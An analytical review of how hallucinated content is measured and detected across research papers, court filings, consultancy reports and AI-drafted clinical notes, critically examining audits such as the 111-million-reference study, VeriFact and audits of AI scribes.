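A correlation of 0.62 would correspond to about 81% agreement if half the pairs were supported and the judge made both kinds of error equally often. That is enough to show that Perplexity and GPT-5 differ, but not enough for an editor to decide which citations to change.

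The difference of 0.29 is more than twice the gap between the best and worst systems that Fan and colleagues tested. Random differences would largely cancel out over 100 reports, but a consistent bias towards one system's style would not. The team also measured agreement on the same 120 reports it had used to adjust the judge's instructions, and Qwen's agent wrote all of them, so agreement on other reports may be lower.

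In *CompareDR*, the judge and the human reviewer chose the same report overall in 69 of 80 pairs, but they agreed less on evidence than on any other dimension. Giving the judge the results of source checks did not change the number of matching choices. A wider review found that the system sometimes violated its instructions by lowering a score because a page was inaccessible.

DEER's F1 of 91.6%, which looks much better than the other results, comes from a very uneven sample. People found 82 of the 100 claims supported and only five unsupported. A program that accepted all 87 of these claims would have an F1 of 97%. The two human checkers agreed well, with a kappa of 0.80, so unclear labels are not the main problem.

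For large-scale checking, Han and colleagues chose a version of DEER's verifier that reads only selected passages and costs $0.95 per 1,000 claims. It judged 67 of the 87 claims correctly. Only five of the claims were unsupported, so at least 15 of its 20 errors were rejections of the 82 supported claims, a false positive rate of at least 18%. When Han and colleagues added claims that they had made false by negating them or changing their numbers, accuracy rose to 88.5%. The verifier evidently catches planted errors well, but five real errors are too few to show how often it would catch the kind that research agents make.

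## Invented references in papers, court filings and official reports

Fabricated references, which cite works that do not exist, should be among the easiest hallucinations to detect, because a program can look up a title without judging what the text claims. Yet they now appear in journals, court filings and reports by large consulting firms. Some of these documents cite real works but misquote or misdescribe them, and looking up the title cannot detect those errors.

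### Looking up 111 million references

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references from 2.5 million papers written since 2020. The papers came from three preprint servers (arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN) and from a random 10% of recent articles in PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical journals. The team estimates that papers in these four collections cited 146,932 fabricated references in 2025.

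The method checks only titles. As Zhao, Wang and colleagues explain in *Supplementary Information for LLM hallucinations in the wild*, it leaves out the 18.2% of references without a title and then has three steps:

1. Search two large databases, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, for the 20 most similar titles. A reference passes if its title is within three character changes of a real one, if the longer title begins or ends with the shorter, or if the differences come to at most 10% of their combined length.
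2. For the rest, have GPT-4o mini discard references to news articles, reports and other non-academic sources, and extract the title again in case the software misread it. Then repeat the search.
3. Search Google Scholar for whatever remains. A reference passes if Google Scholar has the work itself, or if the same title turns up in at least three other records or citing papers.

The first search failed to find 4.9% of the references. Removing non-academic sources cut this to 2.33%, and correcting misread titles cut it to 1.54%, leaving fewer to check in Google Scholar.

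The tolerance for small differences keeps typing errors from counting as inventions. "Attention Is All You Needed" differs by two characters from the title of a famous paper, so it passes. An invented title that resembles a real one also passes, and so does a real title listed with the wrong authors.

### Subtracting the ordinary errors

Some real works are still missing after all three steps, such as articles in small journals that don't publish in English. The share of references that the method couldn't find was fairly stable until late 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. Zhao and colleagues treat that earlier share as the normal level of error and count only the increase since then. They compare references to the same journals over time, so that a shift towards poorly indexed journals doesn't look like fabrication. If *R*ₜ is the number of references in month *t*, and *ε*ₜ is the increase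 in the missing share since November 2022, then

fabricated references in month *t* = *R*ₜ × *ε*ₜ.

Suppose 0.3% of references were missing before ChatGPT and 0.7% are missing now. Out of 100,000 references, 700 are missing, and 300 of those would have been missing anyway. The estimate is therefore 400 fabricated references, but the method can't identify which 400 they are. An editor who rejected all 700 would be wrong about 43% of them.

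The estimate could be too high if more references are missing for innocent reasons than in 2022, for example because the newest papers are not in the databases yet. To test this, eight students searched by hand for 100 missing references from each collection. The share they judged not to exist was broadly in line with the estimates.

| Collection | Fabricated share, August 2025 | Estimated number that month |
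|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | 0.27% | 8,140 |

Nearly two-thirds of the monthly total comes from PubMed Central, whose articles have been peer-reviewed. That number makes sense only if the team multiplied its 10% sample by ten. The figure of 146,932 is conservative in how it treats doubtful references, but the data end in August, so its last four months of 2025 are projected from an exponential curve.

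### What moderators and journals caught

Moderators at arXiv screen submissions before they appear. The audit included 30,981 manuscripts that they had rejected, and by August 2025 about 2.2% of the references in rejected manuscripts were fabricated. Even so, an estimated 78.8% of fabricated references got through moderation. Moderators don't normally check reference lists, so they kept out most of the other 21% by rejecting papers for other faults.

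Journals did no better at removing fabricated references. When the team checked the published versions of 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with missing references, 85.3% of the fabricated references remained. Rates of fabricated references were lowest in the most influential tenth of biomedical journals and highest in the least influential tenth. Among the rest, a journal's influence made no clear difference.

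The fabricated references are also spread across many papers, with a few in each. On arXiv, the share of papers in which up to 10% of references were missing rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share in which at least half were missing rose by only 0.1 points. Editors therefore have to check every reference list rather than look for a few obviously bad manuscripts. Fabrication was more common in papers by small teams and by authors with few earlier publications, but these patterns are far too weak to use for deciding which lists to skip.

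### How often models invent references

In *GhostCite*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models for lists of 10, 20 or 30 references in each of 40 fields of computer science, then looked up the titles in databases and on the web. A title passed if it was at least 90% similar to a real one. Of the 331,809 references that the team could read, half failed.

| Model | References that failed |
|---|---|
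| DeepSeek V3.1 | 14.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 21.8% |
| Qwen3-Max | 23.5% |
| GPT-5 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59.5% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 80.0% |
| Hunyuan-A13B | 94.9% |

The labels are reliable, since 392 of the 400 failed references that people checked were invalid. But the test makes invented references more likely, because a model has to supply 30 papers even in a narrow field where it can correctly cite only 12. All the models also date from 2025 or earlier. The failure rate rose with the supposed year of publication, from 28% for works dated 2000 to 99% for works dated 2025, which many of the models could not have seen in training. A recent date on an unfamiliar reference is therefore a good reason to look it up.

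Real references also recurred more often than invented ones when the researchers repeated a request, so comparing repeated answers could help here as it does with other facts. When the 13 models were asked to judge 50 valid and 50 invalid references one at a time, with web search switched on, they averaged 38% accuracy, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. A score that far below chance suggests that the entries were unusually misleading or that some answers were unusable, so it probably understates what a model can do with a careful search procedure.

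The team then ran its checker on 2.2 million references in 56,381 papers from eight leading conferences on AI and computer security. The checker flagged 2,530 of them, which 16 people spent about a month reviewing.

| Result of the review | Flagged references |
|---|---|
| Valid after a longer search | 1,301 |
| Website, blog or other non-academic source | 490 |
| Real work with wrong details | 136 |
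| Untraceable | 603 |

In 2025, 1.6% of the papers contained at least one invalid reference, compared with an average of 0.9% in the previous five years. The checker wrongly flagged fewer than one in a thousand valid references, but invalid references are so rare in these papers that only 29% of its flags were right.

Some of the untraceable references are older than ChatGPT, so an untraceable reference is not proof of AI use. One security paper from 2022 cited an article called "Heimdallr" from a 2021 conference, but its proceedings contain no such article.

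About 0.03% of the references were invalid, roughly a tenth of the audit's latest rate for arXiv. The gap may exist because these conferences are selective and most of the papers are older. The checker may also have missed some invalid references. The team checked 400 of the references that had passed by hand and found none invalid, but a sample of that size can't rule out a rate as high as 0.75%, more than 20 times what the study measured.

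### Counting court cases

Counts of fake citations in court usually come from *AI Hallucination Cases*, a database by Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris. It held 2,334 cases in late November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). Most involve people without a lawyer, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers, according to *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026).

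Charlotin counts court and tribunal decisions rather than filings. He includes a decision if it found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material. An accusation by the other side is normally not enough, but he includes some decisions in which AI use was alleged and never confirmed. The database omits false citations that nobody noticed or that the court did not mention.

The quarterly numbers fell during 2026, from 462 to 435 to 376, with 117 in the first eight weeks of the fourth quarter. Charlotin largely credits better models and tools. But he often learns of decisions late, so the most recent figures will probably rise, and the fall from 462 to 376 could shrink considerably. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reported 712 decisions in the database at the end of 2025. Subtracting the 2026 cases from today's total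 leaves 944 from earlier years, so he must have added more than 200 old decisions since then.

A fall could also mean that the errors have become harder to spot. The database began with cases like *Mata v. Avianca*, where anyone who looked up the cited decisions could see that something was wrong. Two New York lawyers had cited at least six decisions that ChatGPT made up. When the other side questioned the citations, the lawyers submitted purported copies, which ChatGPT had also written.

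### Real cases with invented quotations

In February 2026, a federal appeals court in New Orleans dealt with a subtler filing, a lawyer's reply brief that cited real decisions but misrepresented them. In *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions* (2026), Chief Judge Jennifer Walker Elrod lists 16 fabricated quotations and five other serious misstatements in the brief. For example, the brief claimed that *Lewis v. Brown & Root* had reversed a penalty against a lawyer, when that decision had upheld one.

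| Check | Problems it could find in the brief |
|---|---|
| Look up each cited case | None of the 21 |
| Search the cited document for the quoted words | 16 of the 21 |
| Read the decisions and the court record | The other 5 |

Checking that a cited case exists takes almost no effort. Hicks describes a tool from the Free Law Project, a non-profit organisation, that compares all the citations in a brief with more than 18 million known ones. Searching for a quotation takes little more effort if the full text is available. Hicks warns that the tool doesn't check whether a case supports the point, so a lawyer has to spend time reading it.

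A search for quoted words has its own weaknesses. In *Fivehouse v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), the court found that the opinion cited for a quotation contained similar language but not the quoted words. An exact search would flag that quotation, but one that allows approximate matches might miss it. The search also covers only text in quotation marks. In *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, Brinsa describes a lawyer who responded to a finding of invented quotations by deleting the quotation marks and keeping the inaccurate account of the cases. The court ordered the lawyer, who chaired his firm's AI committee, to pay $2,500.

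Legal research tools designed to prevent hallucinations by retrieving real decisions before they answer still produce them. In a 2025 study of such tools, Varun Magesh and colleagues at Stanford counted an answer as hallucinated if it was wrong or cited a source that did not support it. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) gives the resulting rates as 17% to 33%. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* cites rates of 58% for GPT-4 and 88% for Llama 2 from an earlier study of general models, though the questions were different. Retrieval makes a tool less likely to invent a case, but the tool can still misread a real one.

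Those rates describe products that have changed considerably since. Hicks cites more recent research that found different kinds of problems in AI-written briefs. Even the strongest models sometimes conceded points unnecessarily, dropped good arguments from earlier filings, or relied on decisions that another court had set aside. Commercial databases can flag decisions that are no longer good law, but only a lawyer who knows the client's case is likely to notice a needless concession.

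### Admitted, found or suspected

A false citation doesn't reveal how it got into a document. The evidence that AI was responsible varies greatly from case to case.

| Case | Evidence of AI use |
|---|---|
| *Mata v. Avianca*, New York, 2023 | Admitted by the lawyers |
| A court filing in Texas | Admitted, after the lawyer first blamed a different tool |
| *Fletcher v. Experian*, New Orleans, 2026 | Partly admitted, then found by the court |
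| A prosecutor's argument in the English High Court, 2026 | Reported by a newspaper |
| *Nash v. Director of Public Prosecutions*, Western Australia, 2023 | Raised by the court as a possibility |
| *State v. Smith*, Nebraska, 2026 | Denied by the lawyer; the court did not settle it |

The lawyer in *Fletcher* didn't mention AI in her first reply to the court and wrote that she had relied on publicly available versions of the cases. The judges did not find this credible and sent her further questions, including whether she had used AI. She then named several legal databases as her sources and admitted using AI, but said she had used it only to organise her arguments and shorten paragraphs. The judges checked the case summaries on the free websites she had named and found none of the false quotations. The court found that AI had written much or all of the brief and fined her $2,500, partly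 for her evasive answers.

A Texas lawyer had started with real citations. According to Bloomberg Government's *Texas Attorney Sanctioned Over AI-Generated Citations in Filing*, he said he had pasted his draft into ChatGPT to improve the writing, and it changed some citations and added others. A writer who checks references only before the final edit would miss these changes.

In the English case, a senior crown prosecutor cited a precedent that does not exist. *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (guestposter, 2026) quotes a *Guardian* report that traces the precedent to an AI answer in an internet search. This is the newspaper's understanding, not a finding by the judges, who called the prosecutor's explanation "unsatisfactory".

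The Nebraska case shows how suspected AI use can be counted as confirmed. Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (2026) reports that the state's supreme court found two fictitious cases in a brief whose author denied using generative AI for that passage. A tracker of AI failures correctly summarised her denial but still listed generative AI as the system responsible, though her denial doesn't prove that AI wasn't used. Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) handles the problem better by warning readers that its entries mix confirmed, suspected and disputed cases. This uncertainty doesn't affect whether a citation is false, but it matters a great deal when people use these collections to measure how often AI makes mistakes.

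### Reports by consultancies and governments

Courts have opposing lawyers with a reason to check citations. A consultant's report often has no such reader, and its errors can last longer.

| Report | Who found the errors, and how | Time until exposure | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| KPMG on AI and customer experience, October 2025 | GPTZero, a company that sells AI detection, checked the citations | Seven and a half months | Withdrawn |
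| Deloitte for the Australian government, July 2025 | Christopher Rudge, a legal academic in Sydney, noticed a book that a colleague had never written | Under two months | Corrected, with a partial refund |
| US government report on children's health, May 2025 | Journalists at the news site NOTUS looked up the studies and contacted the supposed authors | One week | Corrected |

GPTZero has a commercial interest in finding such errors, so its counts need confirmation. The Decoder's *KPMG fabricated AI case studies in a report* reports that the *Financial Times* verified the errors. KPMG had described AI projects at the bank UBS, Britain's National Health Service, Swiss Federal Railways and Transport for London, and all four disputed the descriptions. Tech Edition's *KPMG withdraws AI report after investigation uncovers widespread inaccuracies* confirms that KPMG withdrew the report. This is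 good evidence that the case studies were wrong, but weaker evidence for GPTZero's exact count of bad citations, which the newspaper may not have repeated.

The number of fake citations in a report depends on what counts as fake. City AM's *KPMG report on AI found riddled with AI hallucinations* reports that 40 of the 45 citation titles in a KPMG report were fake. Going Concern's *KPMG Redefines Excellence in the Age of AI* gives a breakdown: five citations were accurate, 28 had garbled details but could be traced to a real source, and 12 were too vague or flawed to trace. A strict comparison of titles would reject the last two groups, 40 citations in all, but only the 12 untraceable ones might be inventions. The garbled citations still make sources hard to find. They suggest careless use of an AI search tool more than invention from nothing, although AI Incident Database's *Incident 1563*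 (2026) notes that the extent of AI involvement remains unconfirmed.

GPTZero has also reported fabricated citations in four publications by PwC Middle East. The OECD's *PwC Middle East Reports Found Riddled with AI-Generated Misinformation* (2026) lists the episode, but its summary is AI-generated and adds no independent count.

Deloitte's corrected report fixed the summary of a court case, the Amato proceeding, as well as citations, according to the correction notice reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison (2025). The notice also stated that the corrections did not affect the report's findings and recommendations. If so, the false references had never supported those findings, but a reader of the first version could not have known that.

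The method of the 111-million-reference audit would have needed changes to work on these reports. Consultants cite news articles, company websites and government pages, which the audit discarded because no comprehensive index of them exists. A checker has to search the open web for these sources, and a missing page may have been moved or deleted rather than invented.

### When an invented reference gets its own record

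Looking up references in a database works only if the database doesn't list fabricated works. Google Scholar creates an entry for a work when other papers cite it, even if it can't find the work itself. Zhao and colleagues found that such entries have multiplied since 2024. A researcher who searches for a fabricated title may now find it listed, apparently with citations, and a program that treats any listing as proof that a work exists would accept it.

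The audit's requirement of three appearances guards against a fabricated title that only one paper has cited, but it fails when many papers repeat the same mistake. Xu and colleagues found a wrong title for AugMix, a well-known image recognition paper, in 16 conference papers, and Google Scholar showed 220 citations of the wrong title, so the audit's rule would accept it.

A stricter check would require a record of the work itself, such as a DOI (a permanent identifier for a publication) that leads to a page with the same title and authors. In an example from Nature (2026), the computer scientist Guillaume Cabanac found a reference with a title similar to that of a preprint he had posted in 2021. The reference named the wrong journal, and its DOI did not lead to his preprint. A search for similar titles might have accepted the reference, but comparing the details showed that it was false.

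But a reference with a wrong DOI may still be to a real work. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* cites an older study of medical references in which models gave the right DOI for only 16% to 20% of the works that existed. When the title leads to a real work but the DOI does not, it makes sense to open the work, correct the reference, and check that the work supports the sentence that cites it.

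## Clinical notes and medical answers

A wrong statement in a medical record can lead to the wrong treatment. Checking clinical text differs from checking a published report because the source is usually one patient's record or the recording of one visit.

### Checking a hospital summary against the record

Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues (2025), in *VeriFact*, built a checker for the part of a discharge summary that describes what happened during a hospital stay. It runs on Llama 3.1 70B, an open model, and works in four steps:

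1. Split the summary into sentences or atomic claims.
2. Split all the earlier notes in the patient's record in the same way, and store the results as "facts" in a searchable database.
3. For each statement in the summary, retrieve up to 50 of the most relevant facts, along with the date and type of the note each came from.
4. Have the model compare the statement with these facts, label it, and give a reason.

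The label "supported" means that the record fully confirms the statement. "Not supported" means that the record contradicts it or confirms only part of it, and "not addressed" means that the record doesn't mention it.

In one example, a model summarised the hospital stay of a 77-year-old man with an infection of the bile ducts. VeriFact marked 27 of the summary's 30 claims as supported. One of the other three was that doctors had put him on a breathing tube because of worsening septic shock. He did have septic shock and a breathing tube, but according to the nursing notes, the tube was for a procedure.

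The splitting step can itself introduce errors. One summary listed four tests together as showing no sign of three conditions. From this, the model produced the claim that a heart ultrasound had shown no infection around the eye, which that scan cannot detect.

### Agreement with clinicians

The test data contain 13,290 statements about 100 intensive-care patients. Each patient has two summaries, one by a hospital doctor and one by Llama. Three clinicians labelled every statement, which took 1,618 hours, or about 2.4 minutes per judgment. The majority view became the final label, and other physicians settled the 478 statements that had no majority. The table covers Llama's summaries, and its last column is an estimate.

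| Unit | Clinicians' agreement with each other | VeriFact's agreement with the final label | Average clinician's agreement with the majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic claims | 88.5% | 88.8% | About 94% |
| Sentences | 84.7% | 92.7% | About 92% |

The first column compares individual clinicians with each other, while the second compares VeriFact with the majority of clinicians, which is a more stable target. The difference between these columns therefore doesn't show that VeriFact exceeds the average clinician's ability to check facts, as Chung and colleagues suggest. The last column gives the share of statements on which the average clinician matches the majority. This is (1 + *A*)/2, where *A* is the agreement between pairs of clinicians, if all disagreements are two against one. It slightly favours the clinicians, because each one's own vote counts towards the majority. VeriFact therefore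 seems about as good as a clinician on sentences and may be somewhat worse on atomic claims.

The high agreement also comes mostly from statements that are clearly supported. Among atomic claims that at least one clinician labelled "not supported", the clinicians agreed only 34% of the time. When one clinician disagrees with the other two, only one of the three pairs agrees, which is 33%. All three must therefore almost never have labelled the same claim "not supported". Because the clinicians agreed so little on what counts as an error, the overall figures are weak evidence of how many errors VeriFact catches.

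The same limit applies to a newer result, cited in *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026). In a 2026 study of hospital summaries, the best checker agreed with clinicians on 93.2% of statements.

### When the record is incomplete or wrong

VeriFact did worse on the summaries written by doctors. Even with "not supported" and "not addressed" merged into one label, its agreement on atomic claims was 79.2%. The doctors had spoken to the patients and read notes from other wards, which the test data did not include, so many of their statements were true of the patient but absent from the record.

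"Not addressed" can mean that a model invented something or that a doctor added something new. Inventions should be deleted and doctors' additions kept, but a checker that has only the record can't tell them apart. The same problem arises when a doctor edits a model's draft. Chung and colleagues expect agreement on such drafts to fall from 88.8% towards 79.2%.

Hospital records are also repetitive. Fox and colleagues cite research that found 54% to 78% duplication between successive notes. Repetition makes both facts and mistakes easier to retrieve. Suppose a doctor wrongly records diabetes, colleagues copy the diagnosis into ten later notes, and someone then corrects it once. A search may return ten notes that repeat the diagnosis and one that corrects it. VeriFact treats everything in the record as true, and its verdicts hardly changed when the researchers presented the dates differently,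 so it may not give the newest note extra weight.

Searching only records from the current hospital stay would avoid some mistakes in older records, but it lowered agreement with the clinicians. Retrieving more facts raised agreement, which was still rising at 50 facts, the most the researchers' hardware could handle.

### Inventions and omissions in consultation notes

AI scribes draft a note from the recording of a visit. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) tested 18 set-ups for this task, with 25 mock consultations each. Two doctors checked every sentence, and a senior clinician settled disagreements. An error counted as major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment.

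| | Hallucinations | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences checked | 12,999 in the notes | 49,590 in the transcripts |
| Sentences with an error | 191 (1.47%) | 1,712 (3.45%) |
| Major errors | 84 (44% of the errors) | 286 (17% of the errors) |
| Major errors per 100 notes | 19 | 64 |

The paper concludes that hallucinations are more likely than omissions to cause harm. This is true of a single error, but omissions were so much more common that there were 3.4 times as many major omissions as major hallucinations.

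Major hallucinations were most common in the plan, the section that tells colleagues and patients what to do next. The paper gives the plan's share as 21%, apparently of all 191 hallucinations, since only that total makes the percentages for each section match whole numbers of errors. About 40 of the 84 major hallucinations would then be in the plan, so a doctor with little time should read that section first. Major omissions mostly concerned the patient's current problems (55%) or past medical, family and social history (35%).

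The notes averaged 29 sentences, so if errors are independent, about 35% of such notes would contain a hallucination.

These rates may be too low for other systems. Asgari and colleagues used GPT-4 and were developing their own company's product. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for studies of medical summaries, gives a range of 1.47% to 61.6% for published hallucination rates, with this study at the bottom.

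### Why checkers miss what a note leaves out

Suppose all 20 claims in a note are supported, but the note leaves out the patient's penicillin allergy. Its factual precision is still 100%, and any method that checks the note claim by claim, including VeriFact, will miss the omission.

A judge that reads both the note and the transcript could in principle notice an omission. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 500 pairs of notes that differed by one planted error. It measured how often a judge gave the flawed note a lower score than the sound one, where 0.5 is guessing. Across eight judge designs, the result was 0.79 to 0.94 for added or altered facts but only 0.50 to 0.63 for missing ones. Rewording the instructions and combining several votes did not solve the problem.

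Reversing the check helped. The model first lists the facts that the transcript establishes, then looks for each one in the note. A version with separate steps caught 24.6% of the notes with an omission, at a false positive rate of 2.7%. A single-prompt version caught 36.9% at 6.2%. Both still missed most omissions, and both failed when the missing fact appeared elsewhere in the note. For example, if an allergy is missing from the allergy list but mentioned in passing in the plan, the check still passes the note.

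Listing facts before writing can increase errors on some tasks. When Asgari and colleagues had GPT-4 extract facts before writing its notes, it produced 25 major hallucinations and 47 major omissions across 25 notes, compared with 4 and 24 with a structured prompt.

*Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation* (2026) points out that a fact may be missing from a note because nobody said it aloud. Checking the note against the transcript can't reveal this kind of omission. A doctor who sees a rash and doesn't mention it will have to add it by hand.

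### Scoring errors by harm

Suppose two discharge letters each make 20 claims, 19 of which are correct. One letter dates an earlier visit to 3 March instead of 4 March. The other gives a drug dose as 50 mg instead of 5 mg. Both letters have a factual precision of 95%, but only the second error could seriously harm the patient.

Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, describe a score that takes harm into account. Physicians at the University of California, Davis, looked for four kinds of error in draft notes: real information included by mistake, omissions, hallucinations and bias. They rated the severity *s* of each kind from 0 (negligible risk) to 5 (serious and imminent risk). The score is

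quality = Σ (1 − 0.2*s*ₖ), summed over the four kinds of error *k*,

so a perfect note scores 4. If the wrong date has a severity of 1 and the wrong dose a severity of 4, the letters score 3.8 and 3.2. The physicians did give a 4 to one improper dose.

Under this formula, a letter with one slight error of each kind also scores 3.2, although it may be much safer than the letter with the wrong dose. The formula also counts ten hallucinations as one, because each kind of error gets a single rating. The median score in the study was a perfect 4.0, yet 19 of the 356 notes (5.3%) contained an error of severity 4 or 5. A count of serious errors is therefore more useful to a hospital than an average score.

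Severity ratings also depend on who gives them. In the same study, a missing CT scan received a 5, and a false statement that a patient had diabetes received a 4. Asgari and colleagues define severity more explicitly, by the worst injury an error could cause and whether it could affect several patients. Written definitions probably help raters agree. When Fox and colleagues tested omissions, two models graded the importance of facts without a rubric, and their agreement was barely better than chance (kappa 0.18). Two models given a rubric reached 0.66, though the models and facts were partly different.

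### Audits of AI scribes

Ontario's public purchasing agency approved 20 scribe systems after testing each on two simulated recordings. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) reports the errors that medical evaluators found.

| Error | Systems |
|---|---|
| Recorded a different drug from the one prescribed | 12 of 20 |
| Invented information, such as a referral for therapy | 9 of 20 |
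| Missed key mental health details in at least one test | 17 of 20 |

Accuracy made up 4% of the purchasing score, compared with 30% for a business presence in Ontario, and a system could score zero for accuracy and still win approval. According to JMIR, physicians objected to the audit because the tests dated from 2024 and doctors are expected to review the notes. Two recordings are also too few to estimate how often these systems make mistakes, but they do show that approval did not depend on accuracy.

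*One note in three* is a larger and more recent audit. In the summer of 2026, Fox and colleagues ran 142 consultations, most of them recordings with actors or existing transcripts, through three commercial scribes. One model searched the 565 notes for errors, and two models then tried to refute each error it found. At least one error survived in 177 notes (31.3%). In one consultation, the clinician advised up to two 500 mg paracetamol tablets four times a day, but the note gave half that dose. Notes from ten telephone consultations described a physical examination, although none could have taken place.

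The error rate depends heavily on what the reviewer counts as an error. In a sample of 115 notes, the strict review found errors in 27.8%. When the researchers told one of the same models to keep as an error anything that a reasonable reviewer would want corrected, the share rose to 96.5%. Error rates from different audits are therefore comparable only if the audits apply the same standard.

Notes written by people also contain errors. Fox and colleagues cite a scribe company's study that found hallucinations in 31% of its AI notes and 20% of physicians' notes. A hospital should therefore compare an AI scribe with its own doctors rather than with a perfect note. UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026) describes a study in which AI notes were consistently worse than clinicians' notes, particularly in thoroughness, organisation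 and usefulness.

### Whether clinicians catch the errors

Hospitals rely on doctors to correct AI drafts before signing them. *From authoring to editing*, a paper on training doctors to use AI scribes, notes that published studies mostly measure time and workload, not whether doctors find the errors.

Records of edits offer only indirect evidence. In the pilot at Davis, the median physician edit changed 9% of the words in a note, and 14.9% of the 960 notes with such records had no edits. Those unedited notes may have been good rather than carelessly reviewed, since physicians found no errors to correct in 68% of the notes they rated in the same pilot. Physicians' average edits ranged from 1.9% to 69.3% of the words, and personal style could account for much of that variation.

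Surveys also leave out the hallucinations that respondents missed. In *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, a trial in outpatient clinics, 47% of the staff who responded had noticed hallucinations.

Fox and colleagues cite a study in which physicians caught planted omissions and inventions at roughly the same rate. *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation* argues instead that omissions should be harder to catch, because the doctor has to reconstruct the visit from memory. Given the study's result, the weakness that Fox and colleagues measured in AI judges may not apply to people, at least while the visit is fresh in their minds.

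Doctors may also be too ready to accept a detector's warnings. In *One note in three*, two clinicians reviewed 46 possible errors without knowing which ones the models had confirmed and which they had rejected. They judged 45 to be real errors, including all 13 that the models had rejected. Either the models were too strict, or people tend to agree when someone asks them to confirm an error. A better test would include sound statements falsely flagged as errors.

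Ontario did not require doctors to confirm in the software that they had reviewed a note, and the Auditor General recommends that it do so. A confirmation button would record who was responsible, but a doctor could press it without reading the note.

### Medical answers and their sources

Patients and doctors also ask models medical questions directly. SourceCheckup, a Stanford system, splits each answer into statements and checks whether the cited sources support them. Unlike the probes that did well on medical answers, it shows which source fails to support which statement. Stanford HAI's *Generating Medical Errors* describes an early test of five models on 1,200 questions, covering more than 40,000 statement-source pairs. Most of the models struggled to produce relevant sources.

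The team reports that its checker agreed with the doctors' consensus more often than the doctors agreed with each other. This is the same uneven comparison as in *VeriFact*, so it is weak evidence that the checker is better than a doctor.

*When fluency outpaces provenance*, a paper on health misinformation, reports that SourceCheckup found that answers with valid links were not always fully supported, even when the model retrieved sources before answering. The paper adds that a source may support a statement and still be wrong for the reader. For example, a trial in adults may not justify a dose for a child.

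Several recent audits checked medical references without testing whether they supported the text. In *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties*, Lotan, Omar and colleagues (2026) examined 4,979 citations from OpenEvidence, a clinical tool that retrieves its sources, and confirmed none as fabricated. *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5* found that only 49% of the model's citations on orthopaedic guidelines matched the PubMed database in every detail. The paper calls this an upper bound on reliability, because a correct reference can still be irrelevant.

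In an August 2026 preprint, summarised in Yesil Science's *AI models fail at medical citations* (2026), Shin, Lee and colleagues tested newer models with web search. The models wrote 270 cardiology reviews with 8,050 references. The share of problematic references was 11.5% for GPT-5.5, 29.2% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 29.6% for Gemini 3.5 Flash. Only 0.6% of the problematic references were outright fabrications, while 77% had a valid PubMed number that led to a different article.

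In these cases, the model may have described the right paper but attached the wrong identifier, a mistake that comparing titles would reveal. Yesil Science describes them as real papers cited for claims they never made, but a wrong identifier is not enough evidence for that.

The researchers also tested an automatic checker on 270 references that experts had reviewed. It caught 60 of the 62 problematic ones and, judging by the published rates, wrongly flagged three of the other 208, so about 95% of its flags were right. With the same error rates, about 90% of its flags would be right for GPT-5.5, whose references had fewer problems.
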